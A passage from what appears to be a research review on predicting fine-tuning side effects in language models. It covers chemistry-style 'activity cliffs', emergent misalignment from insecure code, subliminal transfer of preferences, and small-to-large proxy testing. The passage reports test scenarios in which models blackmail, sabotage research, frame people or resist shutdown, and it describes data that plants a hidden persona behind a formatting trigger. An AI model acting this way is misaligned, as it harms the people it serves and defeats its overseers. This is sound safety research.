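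The benchmark also uses only one training recipe for each target model. Most of the open models were trained with LoRA at rank 16, with three passes through the data, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and batches of 32. OpenAI's service set most of the values for its own models. None of the four signals describes the recipe, so the forecaster gives the same probability for full fine-tuning, which Chen and colleagues did not test. More test cases would show how large the resulting errors are, but correcting them would require a new signal.

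A new failure mode would have no base rate, because the base rate comes from past measurements of the same failure. Without the base rate, the AUROC on the test set falls to 0.655. That is roughly what to expect for a new failure mode, although the other 15 failure modes might partly substitute for the missing base rate.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on other training methods. The researchers trained four base models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed their adherence to 65 others. They used supervised fine-tuning for some of the training and direct preference optimization (DPO) for the rest. DPO uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one, and the researchers used 4,000 pairs for each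 value. To forecast the effects, they compared the model's internal representations of the trained value and each other value. The similarity between these representations had a rank correlation of at most 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for the similarity between written descriptions of the values.

None of these representations was fitted to the measured effects, so the result comes close to external validation, although the best method was chosen afterwards. It suggests that some forecasting is possible beyond supervised fine-tuning and 1,000 examples. But Liu and colleagues used a different predictor and measured a different outcome, how often a model favoured one value when two conflicted, so their result doesn't validate Chen and colleagues' forecaster for DPO.

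Reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues also list as untested, would be harder to cover. The model writes its own answers during training, and a reward makes some of them more likely and others less. An AI auditor therefore has no fixed set of responses to read beforehand, so a forecaster would have to work from the prompts, the reward and the answers the model would probably give.

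## Similar data, different outcomes

A predictor can do well on a demanding external test and still fail on a case that closely resembles ones it got right. Most domain scores would not flag this failure, because they are based on the assumption that predictions are more trustworthy for cases that resemble past ones. Chemists have studied such failures for two decades, and several fine-tuning experiments seem to have produced the same kind of failure.

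### Activity cliffs in chemistry

QSAR works best when small changes to a molecule change its effect only slightly. In a 2006 article on why QSAR often disappoints, G. M. Maggiora argued that there are also activity cliffs, where two very similar molecules have very different effects. On a map where similar molecules lie close together and height shows the strength of their effects, such a pair would form a cliff.

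The structure-activity landscape index (SALI) measures how steep the ground is between two molecules. Guha and Medina-Franco (2014), in *On the validity versus utility of activity landscapes*, define it as

SALI(i, j) = |Aᵢ − Aⱼ| / (1 − sim(i, j)),

where Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the measured activities and sim(i, j) is the similarity of the two molecules, from 0 to 1. For fine-tuning, A can be the change in a behaviour rate. Suppose one dataset raises the rate of misaligned answers by 5 percentage points and another raises it by 45. If their similarity is 0.95, the index is 40/0.05 = 800. If it is 0.5, the index is 40/0.5 = 80. The gap is the same, but only the first pair should surprise anyone.

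A high index can come from a small gap. Two datasets with a similarity of 0.999 score 1,000 if their outcomes differ by a single point, which could easily be noise. As the similarity approaches 1, the index goes to infinity, and *Cholinesterase Inhibitory Activity of Alkylated Quinobenzothiazinium Salts* mentions that chemists usually substitute the highest finite value. Setting separate minimums for the similarity and the gap is safer.

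The main benchmark for cliffs, MoleculeACE, does this. In *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022) tested 24 prediction methods on 30 datasets, each about molecules that act on one protein. They counted a pair of molecules as a cliff if its similarity was at least 0.9 on any of three measures and one molecule was at least ten times as potent as the other. They later found a software bug and retrained the models, which changed some numbers but no conclusions. In the corrected figures, between 9% and 54% of the molecules in a dataset belong to at least one cliff (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2023, *Correction*).

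All the methods tended to make larger errors on these molecules. A fairly simple regression on structural fragments did best on average. Its typical error was higher on cliff molecules than on all test molecules, by 0.08 log units on average and by 0.32 on the worst dataset. The largest gap for any method was 0.52 log units, a factor of about 3.3 in concentration. Neural networks that learned directly from the molecular structure mostly did worse than simpler methods that used descriptors designed by chemists.

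The average excess of 0.08 understates how much larger the error is on cliff molecules than on other molecules, because the overall error includes the cliff molecules. For example, if the overall error is 0.70 and the error is 0.78 on cliff molecules, which make up 40% of the test set, then the error on the other molecules is about 0.64. The difference between the two groups is therefore 0.14.

More training data did not reduce the error on cliff molecules, but it did make the overall error a better guide to it. In datasets with more than about 1,000 training molecules, the methods that did best overall generally did best on cliffs too, but in some smaller datasets they did not. Fine-tuning predictors learn from far fewer than 1,000 datasets, so a good overall score is weak evidence of how well they handle cliffs.

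How common cliffs are depends on the definition. *PAD4-DB*, a 2026 collection of molecules that block one enzyme, defines a cliff as a pair of molecules with a similarity of at least 0.8 and a hundredfold difference in potency. Of its 12,071 similar pairs, 94 (0.8%) are cliffs. Shuffling the potencies among all the molecules would produce about 1,225 cliffs, so similar molecules do tend to have similar potencies. But shuffling them only among molecules with the same core produces about 101, and the difference between that and 94 is small enough to be chance. Cliffs are rare in this collection mainly because molecules with the same core have similar potencies.

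Fine-tuning datasets also come in families, so a predictor could look accurate by learning the average effect of each family, even if it can't identify which datasets will have effects that differ from that average.

### Why distance gives no warning

A domain based on distance is justified if outcomes change gradually. Let d(c, c′) be 1 minus the similarity of two cases, let Y be the average outcome over random seeds, and suppose that for every pair

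|Y(c) − Y(c′)| ≤ L·d(c, c′),

where L is the steepest slope anywhere on the map. Someone who forecasts a new case by copying the outcome of a known case at distance d will then be wrong by at most L·d. To keep the error within a tolerance τ, they should accept only cases with d ≤ τ/L.

Dividing both sides by d gives the index on the left, so L must be at least as large as the highest index of any pair. If the highest index is 80 and the tolerance is 5 points, a new case needs a similarity of at least 1 − 5/80, or about 0.94. A single pair with an index of 800 raises the requirement to about 0.994, so one cliff shrinks the guaranteed domain to near-copies of known cases. Even this is optimistic, because there may be a steeper cliff among untested cases.

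A cleverer predictor can do better than copying, but only if it can tell the two cases apart. If it gives forecasts f₁ and f₂ for two cases whose outcomes differ by 40 points, at least one forecast must be wrong by

(40 − |f₁ − f₂|)/2

or more. When the forecasts are equal, the error is at least 20 points on one of the cases, although both are well inside the domain. Equal or nearly equal forecasts are common, because, as *Multi-channel learning for integrating structural hierarchies into context-dependent molecular representation* points out in a later comparison of thirteen methods on MoleculeACE, models tend to make similar predictions for similar inputs. *Anatomy of potency predictions focusing on structural analogues with increasing potency differences* (2023) traced this to the features that determine the predictions. They were mostly ones that both molecules in a pair had or both lacked,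 which can't explain a difference between the two.

### Noise and missing descriptors

An apparent cliff may just be noise. Guha and Medina-Franco shuffled the activities in six collections of molecules and recalculated the index. For some collections and some ways of describing the molecules, the index values from the real data were indistinguishable from those from the shuffled data. They add that repeating the measurements would be a more direct test, but chemists often have only one measurement per molecule.

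Repeating fine-tuning with new seeds helps researchers distinguish real cliffs from chance differences. Suppose 100 datasets all have the same true effect, and results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one run per dataset, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so about 23 of the 4,950 pairs would differ by 40 points or more by chance. Any of those pairs that happened to contain similar datasets would look like cliffs. With five seeds per dataset, a gap of 40 points between two averages would almost never arise by chance.

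A gap that persists when the runs are repeated may still come from an unrecorded difference. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI should behave before fine-tuning them. Two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. If the descriptors covered only the fine-tuning, the two runs would have a similarity of 1 and an infinite index. Adding a descriptor for the earlier training would turn the cliff into an ordinary difference between two target models.

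The original training data of a model may matter in the same way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained small models from scratch in artificial worlds and varied how much of the unwanted behaviour the original data contained. For harder tasks, misalignment seemed to spread to other areas only if the original data contained enough of that behaviour. The researchers say it is unknown whether this holds for ordinary language, where repeating the experiment would cost too much. Developers rarely publish the composition of their training data, so users of an open model usually couldn't fill in this descriptor anyway.

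Errors blamed on cliffs may also come from a bad predictor. Johnson's reply to Maggiora, *The Trouble with QSAR* (2007), agreed that cliffs exist but doubted that they were the main problem. If they were, a method that tolerates outliers should predict most members of a chemical family well and miss only the few beyond the cliff. In practice, models predicted most members poorly, which suggested that the models themselves were wrong. Johnson blamed the huge number of possible descriptors, which lets chemists find many equations that fit the known data equally well for no physical reason.

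The hidden preferences that Wang, Xu and colleagues taught to Qwen3-14B illustrate this objection well. They made the datasets in the same way, but training raised the preference for Ronald Reagan by 89.0 points and the preference for the UK by only 5.8. A weak predictor explains this record more simply than a cliff does, because the same prediction method also barely beat a forecast of no change on the safety datasets.

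A team needs new data to tell whether a gap in outcomes comes from a missing descriptor or a real cliff. Any two datasets differ in something, so an explanation found afterwards for a single pair is weak. If the team suspects that a certain difference matters, it should make new pairs that differ in the same way and check whether the gap returns.

### Cliffs in fine-tuning data

The best-known candidate comes from the experiments on insecure code. To find out why training on such code made GPT-4o misaligned, Betley's team built a control dataset with the same answers but different requests. Instead of ordinary code, users in the control ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models trained on the control did not become broadly misaligned. Betley's team suggested that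 the answers in the control don't imply that the assistant is malicious.

Whether this is a cliff depends on what the similarity measure covers. If it covers only the answers, the similarity is 1 and the index is infinite. If it also covers the requests and the similarity is 0.9, the gap of about 20 points on the eight selected questions would give an index of about 200. A descriptor for whether the user asked for the flaw would separate the two datasets completely.

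Some existing predictors might handle this pair well. Projection difference compares the answers in a dataset with those the untrained model would write. A model asked for vulnerable code for a class would probably write some, so the difference should be small. A model asked for ordinary code would usually try to write secure code, so the difference should be larger. The AI reader in Chen and colleagues' forecaster would see the users' explanations. But a predictor that used only the answers would give both datasets the same forecast, and would be wrong by at least 10 points on one of them. The pair would make a good test for any new predictor, but nobody seems to have used it as one.

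*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* changed the form of the data while trying to keep the content. It turned bad medical advice into code, insecure code into advice, and a chat dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music into code. In one chat example, a user asks what kind of music the assistant likes, and it says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence. The advice and chat formats produced more misalignment than the code formats, and changing the format cut the effect by 52.5% on average.

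This is a relative figure, so the gap in percentage points depends on the starting rate. A fall from 40% to 19% would be large, but one from 4% to 1.9% would be hard to distinguish from noise. The paired datasets look similar to a human reader, but in the untrained model's hidden states, those in code format lie far from those in advice format. A domain score based on hidden states could therefore flag the reformatted data as unfamiliar when a score based on topic would not.

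Data in different formats also seem to change the model differently. The researchers extracted a "misalignment direction" from each trained model by comparing its hidden states on misaligned and aligned answers. In OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the medical-advice direction from its hidden states lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. A predictor that uses one vector for a trait may therefore work for advice but fail for code.

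Both examples concern data that make a model worse, but Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar pair in data meant to make one better. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant always refused to misbehave reduced the rate only to 15%. When they instead used answers generated with an added instruction to think about ethics, and removed the instruction before training, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant also refused to misbehave in every example in this second dataset, and the main difference was that it gave more of its ethical reasons.

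Projection difference might separate these datasets, though a label such as "refuses to misbehave" would not. Claude wrote the answers in the first set without special instructions, so training on them mostly repeated what the model already did. The answers in the second set were further from what it usually wrote.

### Cliffs in the test prompt

In all these pairs, the training data differ and the test stays the same. A small change to the test can also produce a large change in the result, even though the trained model is the same. Because the measured rate then depends on how the questions are worded, a forecast may be right for one wording and wrong for another, whereas a forecast that misses a sharp effect of the training data is wrong about the model itself. Sensitivity to wording also takes much less work to study, because it requires only more answers from a model that already exists.

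Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure-code control with seven seeds and, like Betley's team, found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. They then wrapped the same questions in a request that resembled the training data, mentioning that the user was preparing materials for a class and that the purpose was legitimate. The average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. With GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%. The two insecure-code datasets therefore do lead to different results on the standard questions, but the control can still cause misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the prompt resembles the training data.

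In the same study, researchers trained models on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. The models said they were Hitler 31% of the time when a test question used the same formatting as the 90 answers. Adding the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples reduced this to nearly 0% in most models. But when the test also included that line, the rate rose to nearly 100%. When the test instead included "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was 0% for some models and 90% for others.

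*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tests whether distance can predict how the effect of training varies between test prompts. The researchers took 2,000 prompts from real conversations and kept the 822 that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each one, they measured the distance between its hidden state in the untrained model and the average hidden state of the training prompts. They fine-tuned six models, each on between one and three of four harmful datasets, for a total of 12 combinations, and had GPT-5.4 score the answers for evilness from 0 to 100. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.07 before training and −0.73 afterwards, so the tendency for answers to closer prompts to be more evil came from the training.

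The correlation is strong partly because the researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20. Averaging removes most of the variation that distance doesn't explain. The ordinary correlation across the groups was −0.72. If evilness falls steadily with distance and the remaining variation is independent between prompts, this corresponds to only about −0.22 for single prompts, so distance would explain about 5% of the variation. Distance is therefore fairly good for predicting which kinds of prompt the training will affect, but poor for predicting the answer to a particular prompt. The researchers also reported the layer with the best result for each combination, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

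The choice of distance measure also matters. The researchers measured the angle between hidden states. When they instead used straight-line distance for a Gemma model trained on insecure code, the correlation changed sign, because the result then depended mostly on the length of the hidden-state vectors.

They also made 200 versions of each of the eight questions that Betley's team had used, by appending random tokens, and sampled 30 answers to each version. Average evilness varied by 52 to 74 points across versions of the same question, depending on the model. Part of this is probably noise. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 40 points, the highest and lowest of 200 such averages would typically differ by about 40 points even if the tokens had no effect.

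But the tokens did have some effect, because evilness was partly predictable. The following table gives the average rank correlation between evilness and each of three predictors. If the predictors were useful, the correlation would be strongly negative for distance and strongly positive for the other two.

| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
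|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Random tokens | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | +0.69 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

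Distance fails almost completely here. It is a single number, so it treats all movements away from the centre of the training data alike, whatever their direction. To find the direction that matters, the researchers fitted a vector v to the 822 prompts by choosing the w that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ [(xᵢ − μ)·w − yᵢ]² + α‖w‖².

Here xᵢ is the untrained model's hidden state for prompt i, μ is the centre of the training data, and yᵢ is how evil the trained model's answer was. The last term keeps the vector small to prevent overfitting. The prediction for a new wording with hidden state x is (x − μ)·v.

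The fitted direction is the only one of the three that works at least moderately well in every row, which shows that the effect of a new wording follows a pattern. But learning that pattern takes the trained model's scores on hundreds of prompts, so the fitted direction can't be used to make predictions before training.

The random tokens were also a bigger change for the model than for a human reader. The tokens and the eight questions alone accounted for between 31% and 64% of the variation in the models' hidden states. As with the reformatted data, a change in outcome that looks abrupt to a reader may reflect a fairly large difference inside the model.

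The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. When they instructed models that had not been fine-tuned to be evil, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same prompts. This is reasonable evidence that prompting and fine-tuning produce different patterns of evil answers across prompts. It is weaker evidence against projection difference, which derives its vector from prompting but predicts the overall level of a trait rather than its pattern across prompts.

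In a related experiment without training, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put the same harmful answers into a model's prompt either as examples of its own behaviour or as evidence about someone else's. Broad misalignment was 30.0 points higher with the first framing for financial advice and 31.6 points higher for sports. This fits the idea that models respond to who is misbehaving and why, as the insecure-code control suggests. But examples can have very different effects in a prompt than in training, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning would produce the same gap.

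### Large effects from dissimilar data

Cliffs are cases where similar data have different effects. Kutasov and colleagues also found the reverse, in which data unlike the test changed the result as much as data that closely resembled it. In their "difficult advice" dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In the test, the AI faces the dilemma itself and has to act, often with software tools. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

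| Training data | Misaligned actions in the test |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Situations like the test, where the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Situations like the test, with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up to about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

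The advice data matched the result of the test-like data with about 1/28 as many tokens. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. In separate experiments, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

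The last row of the table makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the advice data hardly helped without the final rewriting, in which Claude revised each answer to fit those principles more closely. So the quality of the answers seems to matter at least as much as the kind of situation, and the experiment doesn't show how well equally polished answers to test-like situations would have worked. The results also come from one company's models and tests.

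These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that training affects nearby prompts most, because Kutasov and colleagues judged dissimilarity by reading the data and don't report distances between hidden states. The advice data and the test both involve someone who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, so a model's hidden states for the two may be fairly close. Anyone with access to those hidden states could easily measure the distance. A large distance would be good evidence that distance to the test prompts cannot predict how much this kind of training helps.

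The landscape index would not flag any of this, because it is high only for similar pairs. Suppose the advice data and the large test-like dataset have a similarity of 0.3 and their results differ by one point. The index is then 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which is unremarkable. A developer who relied on similarity would probably have dismissed the advice data as irrelevant to the test. The same mistake could be dangerous with harmful data. If a dataset resembles neither the past cases nor the test prompts, its effect is unknown, so there is no basis for forecasting a small one.

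## Moving to a larger or different model

Trying every candidate dataset on a very large model is expensive, so developers often try them on small models first. They reason that if a dataset changes the small models' behaviour, and the change comes from the data rather than from anything peculiar to those models, the same change should appear in the large model. It is at least as tempting to infer that a dataset that did nothing to a small model is safe for a large one. Developers rely on similar reasoning when they apply a before-training predictor to a much larger model than any it has been checked on.

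### A transfer test with 6,575 datasets

Ye and colleagues ran the largest test of this reasoning on their collection, DSSE-1 ("datasets with surprising side effects"). They had found all 6,575 datasets by training one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each dataset made that model show one of eight behaviours more often, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or acting like a person from the nineteenth century. They then trained five other models on every dataset with the same recipe: Llama-3.2 at 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3 at 4, 8 and 14 billion. They counted a side effect as transferring if the trained model's score was above the 95% confidence interval for its score before training.

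For 72% of the datasets, the side effect transferred to all five models. More than 90% of the side effects transferred to the Llama models, and 82% transferred to Qwen3-14B. Ye and colleagues conclude that the side effects are largely properties of the data, which seems right for models of this size.

The first premise is less certain than it looks, because a score above the threshold doesn't always mean the dataset's content changed the model. The team later found that training on ordinary data was enough to pass the threshold for some behaviours. In an extended version of the collection, a dataset's score must also be at least three standard deviations above the average for 40 models trained on random ordinary data. The transfer test did not use this rule, so the 72% probably includes some effects that almost any fine-tuning would have caused.

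The threshold was also very low for some behaviours. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B never acted like a person from the nineteenth century, so its threshold for that behaviour was zero. If the other models' thresholds were similarly low, one odd answer across 81 prompts could count as transfer. This may partly explain why 85% of the datasets for that behaviour transferred to all five models, compared with 55% of those that promote drunk driving.

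On the other hand, some of the failures to transfer are probably noise. When Qwen3-1.7B itself was retrained on the 540 datasets mentioned earlier, the intended effect passed the simple threshold again in 75% of cases, slightly below the 82% for Qwen3-14B. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the collection and different judges, but it suggests that an eightfold increase in size caused few failures beyond those that retraining the same model would cause.

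### Where transfer is weakest

Datasets transferred less often when their effects were hardest to foresee. Three versions of GPT-5.6 read each dataset and picked the behaviour it would induce from a list of eight. When they picked correctly, 84% of the datasets transferred to all five models, compared with 53% when none of them did. (The rate for any single model is higher, because a dataset had to transfer to all five to count here.) Developers most need a small test run when they can't foresee the side effect from the data, but that is also when its result is the least reliable guide to other models.

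One possible reason is that the search kept whatever worked on Qwen3-1.7B, so the most surprising datasets may exploit quirks of that model. Another is that their effects may be weaker, so that noise decides whether they pass the threshold. Retraining Qwen3-1.7B on the datasets that all three auditors missed would help tell these explanations apart. If the effects often failed to return, noise would be the better explanation.

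People find the same datasets hard as the auditors do. The machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time overall, against 50% by chance. They were 24 points above chance on datasets that all three auditors had identified, but only 5 points above on those that none had. So for these datasets, a developer can't make up for an unreliable small run by asking an expert to read the data.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, helped considerably by how often it answered "resists shutdown". It missed the intended behaviour in 82 of 192 trials. In 64 of those 82 it answered "resists shutdown", and 44 of these answers still counted as correct. Without those 44, its score would be about 64%. It still predicted better than the researchers did. When only the intended behaviour counts as correct, it scored 57% and they scored 21%, where chance is 12.5%.

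### When the effect belongs to the model

Subliminal learning is the clearest case where the second premise fails. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with number sequences and favourite animals on Pythia, a family of small open models that exists in several versions. The versions differ in the random weights they started from, or in the order in which they read their pretraining data (the large body of text from which a model first learns language). This let the researchers change one thing at a time. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and counted how many students named the animal with a higher probability than every control did:

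| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

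*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also from 2026, argued that the teacher and student must share their starting weights. That claim is too strong, since some preference is passed on in every row. But the effect is much smaller between different models, and the medians leave out the many students that did not beat every control. A developer who tested such numbers on a small model unrelated to the teacher would usually see almost nothing, and could then badly harm a large related model by training it on them. The effect is occasionally large even between models of different sizes, where the largest rise was 44.8 points.

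The result depends on how the student learns from the teacher. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The direction of transfer still mattered, as Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

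Together with DSSE-1, this suggests that the second premise is safer for some kinds of data than for others. Bad advice has roughly the same meaning for any model that can process the text, but numbers generated by a teacher model seem to be meaningful mainly for closely related models.

### Effects that appear only in large models

All the datasets in DSSE-1 had already worked on a small model, so the 72% doesn't cover data that is harmless in small models but harmful in large ones. Insecure code may be an example. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on it, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) became misaligned with both seeds. Seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters showed no significant effect with either seed. On a ten-point alignment scale, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored on average 3.74 points worse after training on insecure code than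 after training on secure code, while the gap for the smallest models was close to zero. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between model size and this gap was 0.67.

A company that had tested insecure code only on models of up to 32 billion parameters would probably have concluded that fine-tuning on it was safe. The leverage score would at least have given a warning. In the earlier worked example, a 671-billion-parameter model would have a leverage of about 1.75, far above the warning value of 0.5.

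The correlation is less solid than it sounds. Schreiber and Goldstein say that the few models above 200 billion parameters drive it. Two of these are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. They also set the learning rate separately for each model, so size was not the only difference. They counted all the parameters of each model, even though some models use only a fraction of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion. Measured by parameters used per token, both are smaller than Llama-3.1-70B, which became misaligned with only one seed.

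Whether a trial on a small model reveals a danger also depends on the data. When the same researchers trained twelve models on reckless medical advice, all twelve became misaligned, and larger models tended to be more misaligned (a correlation of 0.90). A trial on a small model would have shown that this dataset was dangerous, but would have understated the danger for larger models.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a newer benchmark, trained eight open models on several harmful datasets and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. Most of these models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation comes from much larger ones, so both results could be right. The two newest models were the least susceptible, so how developers train their models may matter more than size within this range. But low average susceptibility can hide a large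 change in one behaviour. Gemma 4-31B shifted by an average of only 0.079 across eight behaviours, but by 0.425 in deception.

### What small proxies predict well

Developers have more experience with a related problem, choosing the data for pretraining. Repeating the full run for each dataset is too expensive, so they train small "proxy" models on the datasets and assume that the best one for the proxy will also be best for the large model. Several groups have tested this assumption.

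In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and measured their loss on six kinds of test text. The losses of a 57-million-parameter proxy correlated strongly with those of the 760-million-parameter model, although the proxy used 175 times less computation. The smallest proxy, which used 370 times less, predicted poorly on two of the six tests, both of which involved answering factual questions. A proxy could be informative about a task even when its own answers were no better than random guesses. Measuring a small model's probabilities instead of counting its answers may therefore give evidence about a behaviour the model never shows.

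A correlation across ten very different datasets is a fairly easy test, though. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 datasets, many of them variants of one another. When they compared two datasets using models with 150 million parameters, the better one was also better for a model with 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. None of the eight methods they tried for fitting a curve through several sizes and extrapolating it did better.

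Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. For easy science questions, small models could rank the datasets with 100,000 times less computation than the full run. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, hardly anything worked except partly trained versions of the large model itself. For some tasks, measuring the probability of the correct answer worked better than counting correct answers, which supports the suggestion about behaviours that a small model never shows. Nobody seems to have tried this with the side effects of fine-tuning yet.

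Proxy rankings can also depend on how the small model is trained. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. They explain this with a single training step on a dataset with loss ℓ. If the learning rate is η, the step changes the loss on the test text by about

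Δℓ_test ≈ −η ∇ℓ_test·∇ℓ + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ,

where H describes the curvature of the test loss. When η is tiny, the first term decides the ranking, and it measures how well the data and the test pull the weights in the same direction. At ordinary learning rates the second term can reverse the order. Using a tiny learning rate for the proxies raised the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter one to above 0.95 across 23 datasets.

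This remedy may not work for side effects. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate, about three quarters of the misalignment disappeared while the model still learned the task. A proxy trained at a very low learning rate could therefore fail to show the effect a developer is looking for.

Proxies for fine-tuning have been tested less, mostly by researchers who want to select the most useful examples from a large pool. They seem to work fairly well within one model family. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between results at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, though from a single check. In *SPICE* (2026), proxies with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters chose subsets that were at least as good as the full data for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

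Changing the model family caused more trouble. The same study found that a Llama proxy chose worse data for a Qwen model than a Qwen proxy did. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026), data selected for Qwen worked no better on Llama-3.2-3B than data from a simpler sampling method. The selection became useful once the researchers re-estimated each example's value on Llama, even though they kept the mixture proportions they had found with Qwen. Closeness to the target model can even matter more than size. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compressed Qwen3-4B to 1.5 billion parameters, and this proxy chose better data for Qwen3-4B than the standard 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

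This is compatible with DSSE-1, where over 90% of the side effects transferred from Qwen to Llama. Ye and colleagues checked only for a detectable effect, while choosing the best examples requires getting many small differences right. A forecast that a behaviour will become more common probably transfers between model families better than a forecast of how much more common it will become.

These proxy studies all measure loss or skill at useful tasks. They give some support to the idea that data affect small and large models in similar ways, but a dataset's effect on a model's honesty could easily be less consistent across model sizes than its effect on how well the model answers science questions.

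### When trends do not extrapolate

With results from several sizes, a developer could try to fit a trend. The loss of a language model falls smoothly as its size, data and computation increase, and researchers call the formulas that describe this scaling laws. Some have extended them to the score y on a particular task, with a curve such as

y = a·exp(c·x) + b,

where x is the model's loss on a fixed set of text and a, b and c come from fitting smaller models.

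Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) closely followed such a curve. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a trend, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. A curve fitted to the flat part could not have predicted the jump. Training on insecure code seems to fit this last pattern, with little effect in most models below 200 billion parameters and a strong effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, but a handful of large models is too few to confirm it.

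A trend in one study can also disappear in another. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two groups had both used and found that performance on three of them scaled differently between the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one study and improved smoothly in the other. On BoolQ, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss, but a trend appeared in the other study, which covered a wider range of losses. This could also explain why one group found that larger models are more susceptible to misalignment and another did not.

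Some of the same researchers later found more encouraging results. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws for loss hold even for models with 4 million parameters, but only if the training settings are tuned thoroughly. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations the law was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so if a side effect doesn't appear in a small model, the reason may be the training settings rather than the model's size.

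The study is not enough to forecast side effects. It concerns loss, and the researchers warn that small errors compound even when extrapolating loss. They also limit their advice to experiments that change the model and keep the data fixed, so it doesn't cover a developer who has both a new dataset and a new large model.

### Size, family and earlier training

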